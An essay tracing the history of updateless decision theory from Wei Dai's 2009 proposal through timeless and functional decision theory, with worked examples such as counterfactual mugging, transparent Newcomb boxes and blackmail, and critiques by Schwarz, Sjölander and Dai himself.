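Dai's second example suggests why updating works so well elsewhere, even if it goes wrong here. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones, and before each draw the AI states a probability p that the ball will be red. It scores log p if the ball is red and log(1 − p) if it is white, and aims to maximize its average total score over all possible orders of the balls. The input to S is the list of colours drawn so far.

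Suppose the first ball was red. An agent that updates drops every order that begins with white. Four of the nine remaining balls are red, so it predicts 4/9. A UDT agent keeps every order at its original weight. The orders that begin with two reds have a total weight of ½ × 4/9 = 2/9, and those that begin with red and then white have a total weight of ½ × 5/9 = 5/18. The orders that begin with white never call S with the input "red", so they add the same amount to the average whatever S returns. The agent therefore maximises

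2/9 × log p + 5/18 × log(1 − p),

and the best p is 2/9 divided by the sum of 2/9 and 5/18, which is again 4/9.

The two agents agree because the score in the discarded orders does not depend on what S returns on "red". In counterfactual mugging, the discarded run does depend on what S returns on "tails", because the predictor works out that output. Updating is a safe shortcut as long as the choice does not affect the possibilities that updating removes.

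### All of mathematics

Dai's third example is the Level IV multiverse, Tegmark's name for his ensemble of all mathematical structures. The AI would need preferences over all of them, perhaps expressed as a utility function over sentences of set theory. It would "optimize" mathematics, or at least the parts that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about. Dai suggested making the Level IV multiverse the default setting for decision theory because, as he had argued in 2006, an agent cannot tell which structures exist and need not care only about the ones that do.

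In 1998, Dai had been unable to see what a choice could change if every universe exists anyway. His answer now was that the output of S is a mathematical fact, and that by computing it the agent settles all the other facts that depend on it. In the comments he wrote that the theory "fell out of Tegmark's multiverse", because if all mathematical structures exist, he could not see what consequences a choice could have other than logical ones. But S returns only one output on X, so to consider any other output, the agent has to ask what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. While it does not know which output it will return, it can treat each one as possible, but it then needs a way to reason under logical uncertainty.

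Dai had no such method, and the mathematical intuition merely stands in for one. One reader proposed avoiding the problem by having the world program mark each prediction of the agent's choice as a call to an oracle. The agent could then substitute each possible choice for the oracle's answer and see what happens. Dai asked how an AI that met Omega in real life would know where to put the marks. It would have to work out for itself what other programs do. By Rice's theorem, no general method can answer all such questions correctly, so the AI would need methods that are sometimes wrong and a way to allow for their errors. Dai was also unsure whether maximising expected utility is the right response to logical uncertainty, and called that approach a placeholder.

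He also left open how to translate human preferences into preferences over programs. People's wishes are vague and concern the physical world, while U has to assign a definite value to every list of execution histories. The AI's choices will serve its designer only if the translation is faithful. A commenter asked why Dai took on all of mathematics before solving the problem for simple, finite worlds. Dai replied that he wanted people to see how much work was left, and that he had been interested in the subject for too long to resist.

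### Timeless decision theory

Dai wrote the post partly because Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish his timeless decision theory (TDT) soon. Dai knew what the theory was supposed to achieve, but not how it worked. In July, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* (Yudkowsky, 2009) had reported that a TDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with another TDT agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It also pays in Parfit's Hitchhiker, where a driver who is expert at reading faces will rescue you from the desert only if he can see that you will give him $100 in town. Yudkowsky asked for help with the problems he had not solved but did not explain the theory, which he thought would take a long series of posts.

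Six days after Dai's post, Yudkowsky published a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). A TDT agent chooses as though it controlled the output of its own abstract computation, a rule Yudkowsky had recommended in 2003. He represents this with a causal diagram, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. He imagines two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both about to multiply 123 by 456. You know exactly what state each is in, so by the usual rules for such diagrams, you should learn nothing more about one display from seeing the other. But if you hear that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, you will conclude that the one on Venus does too. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the unknown result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display.

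A TDT agent represents its own decision with a node of this kind. It sets the node to each possible output in turn, works out the effects and picks the output with the best expected result. In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from the node to both the prediction and the act, so "one box" yields $1,000,000 and "both boxes" yields $1,000. A UDT agent also takes one box, because the world program calls S twice, once to make the prediction and once to make the choice.

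Neither theory is meant to treat every correlation this way. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines a gene that makes people both chew gum and tend to die of throat abscesses. Chewing lowers the risk of death from 99 to 89 per cent for people with the gene, and from 11 to 8 per cent for people without it. But most chewers have the gene, so 90 per cent of chewers die of abscesses, against 10 per cent of everyone else. An EDT agent goes by the overall figures and avoids gum. A TDT agent chews it, because no causal arrow leads from the decision to the gene. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (AlephNeil, 2010) argues that a UDT agent would likewise smoke in an equivalent case about smoking, because the designer writes S from scratch and a gene cannot already have determined part of it. One commenter thought this looked like cheating. Dai's formula does not settle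 the question, because the answer depends on which consequences the mathematical intuition assigns to each output.

Yudkowsky uses commitment to separate the gum case from Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist would want to commit to taking one box before the predictor acts, but has no reason to commit to avoiding gum. By this test, counterfactual mugging belongs with Newcomb's problem, since a commitment to pay has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss. Yet a TDT agent, as Yudkowsky then described it, does not pay. It takes everything else it knows as given, including the toss result. Setting its decision node to "pay" still changes what Omega predicts, but Omega gives it nothing after tails. In July, Yudkowsky had listed the case among his unsolved problems, with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. He was sure that the agent should pay, because an agent that expected such offers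 would rewrite itself to pay. But he had no general rule that gave this answer once the agent knew how the coin had landed.

Dai soon challenged Yudkowsky's claim that TDT agents would have no reason to rewrite themselves. In his example, you submit a program to join two TDT programs, which can read its code. Two of the three then play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing which opponent they face. They get 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone defector gets 6 while the other player gets nothing. If you submit a CDT program, it will defect. A TDT program has an even chance of facing its twin, so it cooperates, which yields an average of ½ × 5 = 2.5, while defecting would yield 1. Your CDT program therefore scores 6 if it plays, whereas a TDT program would have scored 5. Yudkowsky answered that his claim didn't cover this class of problems, and that the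 TDT programs might defect to discourage you from submitting a CDT program. He had no theory of who gets to make such threats first. UDT programs would face the same difficulty, because they too expect their twins to choose as they do.

Dai and Yudkowsky had reached their shared idea separately. Dai had spent days polishing his post because he expected to have to defend it, but Yudkowsky congratulated him on finding the key insight behind TDT. When Dai asked why he had not told people earlier that the theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, Yudkowsky said he had been saving the idea for a PhD thesis and using it to test would-be AI researchers. Yudkowsky added that he still could not handle counterfactual mugging, and Dai pointed him to the passage about not updating, which Yudkowsky had overlooked. Yudkowsky then began to call the proposal Dai's "updateless" decision theory, and the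 name stuck. Dai credited Nesov with both counterfactual mugging and the idea of solving it without updating.

Yudkowsky also noticed what the theory implied for anthropic reasoning, and called it "a huge bullet to bite". Suppose you wake in a red room if a coin falls tails. If it falls heads, one copy of you wakes in a red room and a googolplex of copies wake in green ones. If you find yourself in a red room, then under SSA, with all the copies in the reference class, you should be almost certain the coin fell tails, because hardly any of the copies after heads see red. A UDT agent bets as if the chances were even, because one person in a red room makes the bet whichever way the coin falls.

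### Whether to pay

Many of Nesov's readers were not convinced that they should hand over the money. One saw no reason to give up $100 when the game would never be repeated. Another asked him to imagine that the coin had landed heads and Omega was apologising for giving him nothing, because it had predicted that he would refuse to pay. The second reader argued that he would then wish he had been the sort of person who pays, and that being that sort of person means paying when Omega asks. The first reader replied that the two results were no longer equally likely. He had already lost the toss, and paying could not improve his chance of getting $10,000.

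Both were right about the numbers. The $4,950 is an average that includes a prize the person being asked knows he will not get, so it gives someone who thinks only the actual result matters no reason to pay. A better argument for paying is that, before the toss, an agent that judges only by the actual result would want to replace itself with one that doesn't. But a causal theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that it is good to be disposed to pay and still irrational to pay.

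Refusing is harder to defend in a symmetric version of the game. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin falls, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other result. People who always pay end up $9,900 richer every time, and people who always refuse gain nothing. In Nesov's version, people willing to pay do better only on average, and everyone who actually pays loses $100.

Another commenter gave a more familiar version of the case. A sweepstakes van comes to your street with two $100 tickets left, one of which will win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour buys one for you, and it loses. Several readers felt that they would owe him the $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you might also pay him to preserve the friendship or so that he would do the same again, and Nesov's puzzle excludes such reasons.

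There might also be a being that rewards refusal, such as one commenter's "No-mega", which asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Let m be the prior probability of meeting Omega and n that of meeting No-mega. A policy of paying gains 4,950m dollars on average, and a policy of refusing gains 10,000n, so paying is better only if n is less than 0.495m. An agent that updates disregards No-mega once it meets Omega, but a UDT agent keeps using the prior probabilities of both. If it began by thinking No-mega at least half as likely as Omega, it will refuse to pay even after meeting Omega.

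## From UDT1.1 to functional decision theory: two test cases

The UDT agent Dai described in 2009 chooses one output for the input it has received. He assumed that such agents would arrive at the best overall plan, because each instance would account for its logical connection to the others. In February 2010, he found a case where this seemed to fail.

### Two numbered copies

In *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy* (Dai, 2010), Omega copies you and tells each copy its number, 1 or 2. Each copy has to choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike. Suppose you care about the total, so choosing differently is worth $20.

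Under the original theory, which Dai now called UDT1, copy 1 compares the consequences of returning A and of returning B on the input "1". These depend on what the same program returns on the input "2", which copy 1 has to estimate using its mathematical intuition. Both options are worth nothing if it treats the two outputs as always equal, $20 if it treats them as always different, and $10 if it gives the other copy an even chance of choosing either option. Copy 1 is indifferent in every case, so it needs a rule for breaking ties, such as choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. Copy 2 reasons the same way and uses the same rule, so both choose A and get nothing.

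Dai's revised version, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first. It compares whole policies, where a policy is a complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs. There are four of them here:

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Total winnings |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for first place, but both copies break the tie in favour of the same policy because the calculation does not use their numbers. If they settle on the second row, each copy looks up its number there, so copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

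McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, put both versions into the same notation. UDT1.1 keeps the form of Dai's original formula, but a policy f takes the place of the single output:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

where E is a list of execution histories, U(E) is its value, and M(f, E) is the probability that the mathematical intuition gives to E if the agent follows f. The sum runs over all such lists. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility and returns f*(X). It has to do this only once if it remembers the result, but the number of policies grows quickly. With 20 possible inputs and two possible outputs, there are already more than a million.

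UDT1 could also win the $20 if its intuition associated A with success on the input "1" and B with success on the input "2". But whoever supplied that intuition would already have decided which copy should do what, and UDT1 has no step in which the agent can make that decision itself.

### Policy selection and logical counterfactuals

Around this time, the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that Yudkowsky had co-founded, invited Dai to a small workshop on decision theory. He found that many people there had followed the everything-list for years and liked the idea that all possible universes exist. The three authors he had cited when he founded the list also had connections to the institute. Bostrom and Tegmark were on its advisory board, and Schmidhuber had spoken at its Singularity Summit in 2009.

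The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), MIRI researchers Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein separated UDT into two ideas. One is policy selection, in which the agent chooses the best policy and then applies it to what it has observed. The other is the use of logical counterfactuals, which are suppositions that a fixed computation has a different output from its actual one.

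Their blackmail examples show why an agent might need both. A researcher can release a virus that will cost him and an artificial agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He can predict the agent from its source code, and releases the virus only if he is sure the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. If a CDT agent selects its policy before he obtains the code, it will choose to refuse, which causes him to predict a refusal and not release the virus.

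Now suppose the researcher already has the agent's original code when the agent gets a chance to modify itself. The agent's present choice can't causally affect the old code or what he infers from it, so even the CDT agent that selects policies will pay. To see a reason to refuse, it has to suppose that its algorithm gives a different output wherever it runs, including in the researcher's prediction. Policy selection alone isn't enough here, just as logical counterfactuals alone weren't enough for the numbered copies.

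Neither idea was unique to Dai. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the philosopher David Gauthier argued for choosing among global policies in 1994, and that Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne applied the idea to an infinite decision problem in 2004. In 2010, Christopher Meacham published a procedure similar to Dai's. Soares and Fallenstein credit Yudkowsky and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with independently discovering the idea behind logical counterfactuals.

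### Functional decision theory

MIRI's best-known theory of this kind is functional decision theory (FDT). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes an agent that treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and picks the output that would turn out best. Two physical systems that compute the same function, like Yudkowsky's calculators on Mars and Venus, both "subjunctively depend" on it. An FDT agent imagines a world where its function gives a different output, where everything that depends on that output changes and the rest stays the same.

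Yudkowsky and Soares express this as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is the agent's observation, a is a possible act and V is the value of the outcome. The operation "do" sets one node of the graph and recalculates everything downstream of it. A CDT agent updates on x and then sets the node for its physical act. An FDT agent does not update on x. It sets the node for the output of its decision function on x, using x to find the right node, much as UDT1 uses its input to identify the calls it is answering.

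The published formula chooses an act for one observation. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version that chooses policies, and that the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. The problem of the numbered copies is one of these. Under the published formula, copy 1 sets the node for the input "1" but not the node for "2", so it faces the same tie as a UDT1 agent. The version that chooses policies avoids the tie in the same way as UDT1.1.

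The paper lists Dai's 2009 post as one of six earlier works with similar ideas. The others are by Gauthier, Drescher, Meacham, Spohn and Yudkowsky himself. The paper leaves open the problem that Dai had left to the mathematical intuition. An FDT agent needs a graph that includes logical dependence, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for constructing one. They argue that the task cannot be hopeless, because people do reason about unproved mathematical claims and about those who are predicting them.

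### Two transparent boxes

Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem shows how far FDT departs from older theories. Both boxes are now transparent. Box A holds $1,000. The predictor, who is right 99 times in 100, has put $1,000,000 in box B if she predicted that you would leave box A behind after seeing that both boxes were full. You see that both are full. Should you leave the $1,000?

Under CDT and EDT, you should take both boxes, because you then get $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. The prediction no longer matters, since you can see the money.

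An FDT agent asks which output on seeing two full boxes would be best. If its function returns "one box", the predictor fills box B with probability 0.99, and if the agent finds the box empty, it takes the $1,000. The expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. If its function returns "both boxes", box B is full only when the predictor is wrong, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent therefore leaves the $1,000 when it sees two full boxes, and with these prizes it would do so even if the predictor were right only 50.1 per cent of the time.

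The results for 100 agents of each kind make the disagreement clearer:

| | Box B full | Box B empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDT agents | 99 agents get $1,000,000 each | 1 agent gets $1,000 | $990,010 |
| CDT agents | 1 agent gets $1,001,000 | 99 agents get $1,000 each | $11,000 |

CDT agents who see a full box get $1,000 more than FDT agents who see one, and the two kinds do equally well when the box is empty. But FDT agents are far richer on average, because they usually see a full box.

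Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for judging by the average. First, CDT and EDT agents would themselves commit to taking one box if someone warned them of the game in advance, and it should be rational to act as one would have committed to act. Second, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in box B, although a rational agent should not expect information to make it worse off. Third, FDT agents get more of what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the problem has the same structure as Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which many people think you should pay the driver after you have reached town. If the structure is the same, it is hard to justify both paying the driver and taking both boxes.

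### Acts or dispositions

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal, whose editors rejected it although he had recommended major revisions. He then published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2018). When you can see $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in the other, taking both guarantees you an extra $1,000. He thinks how the money got there is irrelevant, because you are not choosing whether to face a full box. He accepts that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent would also consider which situations it was likely to meet, but he does not think this tells the agent what to do once it is in one of them.

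His objection has more force in cases of blackmail, where the loss can be much larger. In an example that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a blackmailer runs a program that will cost you $1,000,000 unless you pay $1,000, and she runs it only if she predicts that you will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment from 9 in every 10,000 people who would refuse. Someone who would pay always loses $1,000, while someone who would refuse loses $900 on average. An FDT agent therefore refuses even after it has been blackmailed, and then loses $1,000,000. Schwarz calls such advice insane, but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

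Some defenders reply that you can't be sure you are the real person being blackmailed, because you might be hypothetical, existing only in the blackmailer's prediction. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The defenders' reply is stronger if the blackmailer predicts by running a detailed simulation, as in Finney's version of Newcomb's problem. If the blackmailer works from a few facts about your character, the prediction gives you no such reason to doubt that you are real.

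Schwarz also argues that FDT agents do not always do better, even on average. In his example, you are deciding whether to have a child, which would make your life miserable, and your father probably followed FDT when he faced the same choice. Suppose, for illustration, that a happy life is worth 100, a miserable one 10 and not existing 0. Suppose also that there is a 95 per cent chance that your father followed FDT, and that he would have had you anyway if he didn't. If FDT recommends having children, you exist and are miserable, which is worth 10. If it recommends against, you have only a 5 per cent chance of existing, which gives an expected value of 5. FDT therefore recommends having the child, although you already exist and could have a life worth 100 by remaining childless.

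Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They have no formal definition of fairness and recognise that a simple one would be hard to find. For example, if someone punishes anyone who acts like a copy of an FDT agent, an FDT agent will always lose. If Schwarz's example is unfair because the outcome depends on what your father did, then the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, the first example Yudkowsky and Soares use to recommend FDT, is also unfair, because its outcome depends on what the other twin does.

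Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains more generally that decision theorists often say one theory outperforms another, or gets a case right, without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. Sjölander, a statistician, proposes measuring a theory's performance by the average utility that people would get if a policymaker could make all of them follow it.

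He applies it to the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, with a small prize x and a large prize z. Let Δ be the amount by which making people follow CDT instead of EDT raises the chance that the predictor expects them to take both boxes. CDT gains x, because its followers take the extra box, and loses zΔ, because the predictor leaves the other box empty more often. So CDT does better if Δ is less than x/z, which is one in a thousand for prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000. CDT does better if the predictor relies only on age, sex and education, because imposing a theory doesn't change her predictions. If she reads people's brain activity, imposing a theory may change her predictions completely, in which case EDT does better.

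FDT appears to do well by this measure. An FDT agent that understood the first predictor would take both boxes, because that predictor's prediction does not depend on the agent's decision function. With the second predictor, it would take one box. But the measure concerns which theory someone should impose before the predictor acts. Schwarz could accept these results and still maintain that a person who sees two full boxes should take both.

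The disagreement can also be treated as a question about promises. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the puzzling recommendations come from something like cooperating with your past self, and that they seem less strange if we stop presenting them as decision theory. This would let a causal theorist leave the $1,000 without giving up CDT. The theorist would still have to explain why you should keep a commitment you never made, as in Nesov's mugging.

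### Dai's later doubts

Dai had become less confident than MIRI by 2023. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023), he suggested that MIRI might have interested more philosophers if it had presented this line of thought as a source of new problems, rather than presenting FDT as a clear advance. He soon added that this was probably unfair, since MIRI had sent him drafts and he did not think he had objected. UDT had looked more like a clear advance in the early days, when it seemed to solve several problems at once, but he was no longer sure it was even on the right track.

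One of Dai's problems concerns indexical values, which are preferences that refer to "me", "here" or "now". Suppose you are selfish and about to be copied, and copy 1 can give up $1 so that copy 2 gets $10. Before the copying, you might become either copy, so you want copy 1 to pay. Afterwards, copy 1 cares only about itself and refuses. Your earlier self would therefore want to change your later values. UDT avoids this conflict because its utility function applies to whole histories of the world and doesn't refer to "me". But people seem to have indexical values, and Dai did not know what they should do about them. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher with her own theory of rational agents, compared the conflict to one between a person's present and future selves, and thought that rational copies should settle it by negotiating.

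Anthropic reasoning, the subject that had started Dai's search, was also on the list. In the 1997 copying question, how much you should pay for a ticket depends on whether you add up the copies' winnings or average them. UDT can accommodate either preference but does not determine which you should have, and Dai asked where such preferences come from. He knew of no good reason to think the approach was wrong. But he did not consider the problem solved until someone could show either which preferences are right or that there is no fact of the matter, and he noted that people do not have "a great track record" of solving ethical problems.

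Commitment races arise when agents can gain by committing first. If two drivers are heading towards each other and one visibly locks her steering wheel, the other has to swerve. Both drivers therefore have a reason to hurry, and they will crash if both lock their wheels. When agents can predict each other by reasoning, one can be first without acting earlier in time. It might commit before working out what the other will do, and so leave the other to adapt. The obvious remedy is to extend updatelessness to logic, so that an agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before making such calculations. Dai thought it was unclear how to do this. One of his readers had been trying to formalise the idea for several months and had also run into commitment races.

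The last problem goes back to the 2009 contest in which a CDT program did better than two TDT programs. This can happen without deception, even if all the players know that one of them follows CDT, as long as they don't know which. The CDT agent then has no reason to become more like the others, which Dai thought took away a major argument for UDT. One reader suggested that the advantage belongs to whichever group is smaller. Dai replied that TDT agents don't gain the advantage when they are the minority. With the payoffs he used in 2009, a lone TDT agent among two CDT agents knows that its opponent will defect, so it defects too, and everyone gets 1.

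Kosoy answered that no theory can be best against every opponent. Any sensible driver will swerve to avoid a rock, and the rock then does better than the driver. Dai objected that a rock is not a decision theory, so nobody would ask whether to become one. Kosoy then described agents that start by demanding their best possible result and gradually lower their demands until some group of them can secure what it demands. A CDT agent could become one that lowers its demands slowly, and it need not lose by the change in the three-player game. She corrected some of her earlier claims and maintained that progress on her theory supported the intuition behind UDT. Dai found her account of the game plausible if the mathematics worked out, but it left open how an agent should choose its initial beliefs, and he still regarded most of his problems as "wide open".

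Decision theory was still on Dai's list of problems in November 2025. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai, 2025) collects problems related to AI risk that he had tried to make easier to recognise for others, including researchers, company leaders and policymakers. It puts decision theory among the philosophical problems, next to probability theory, and has a separate entry for how bargaining interacts with logical uncertainty.
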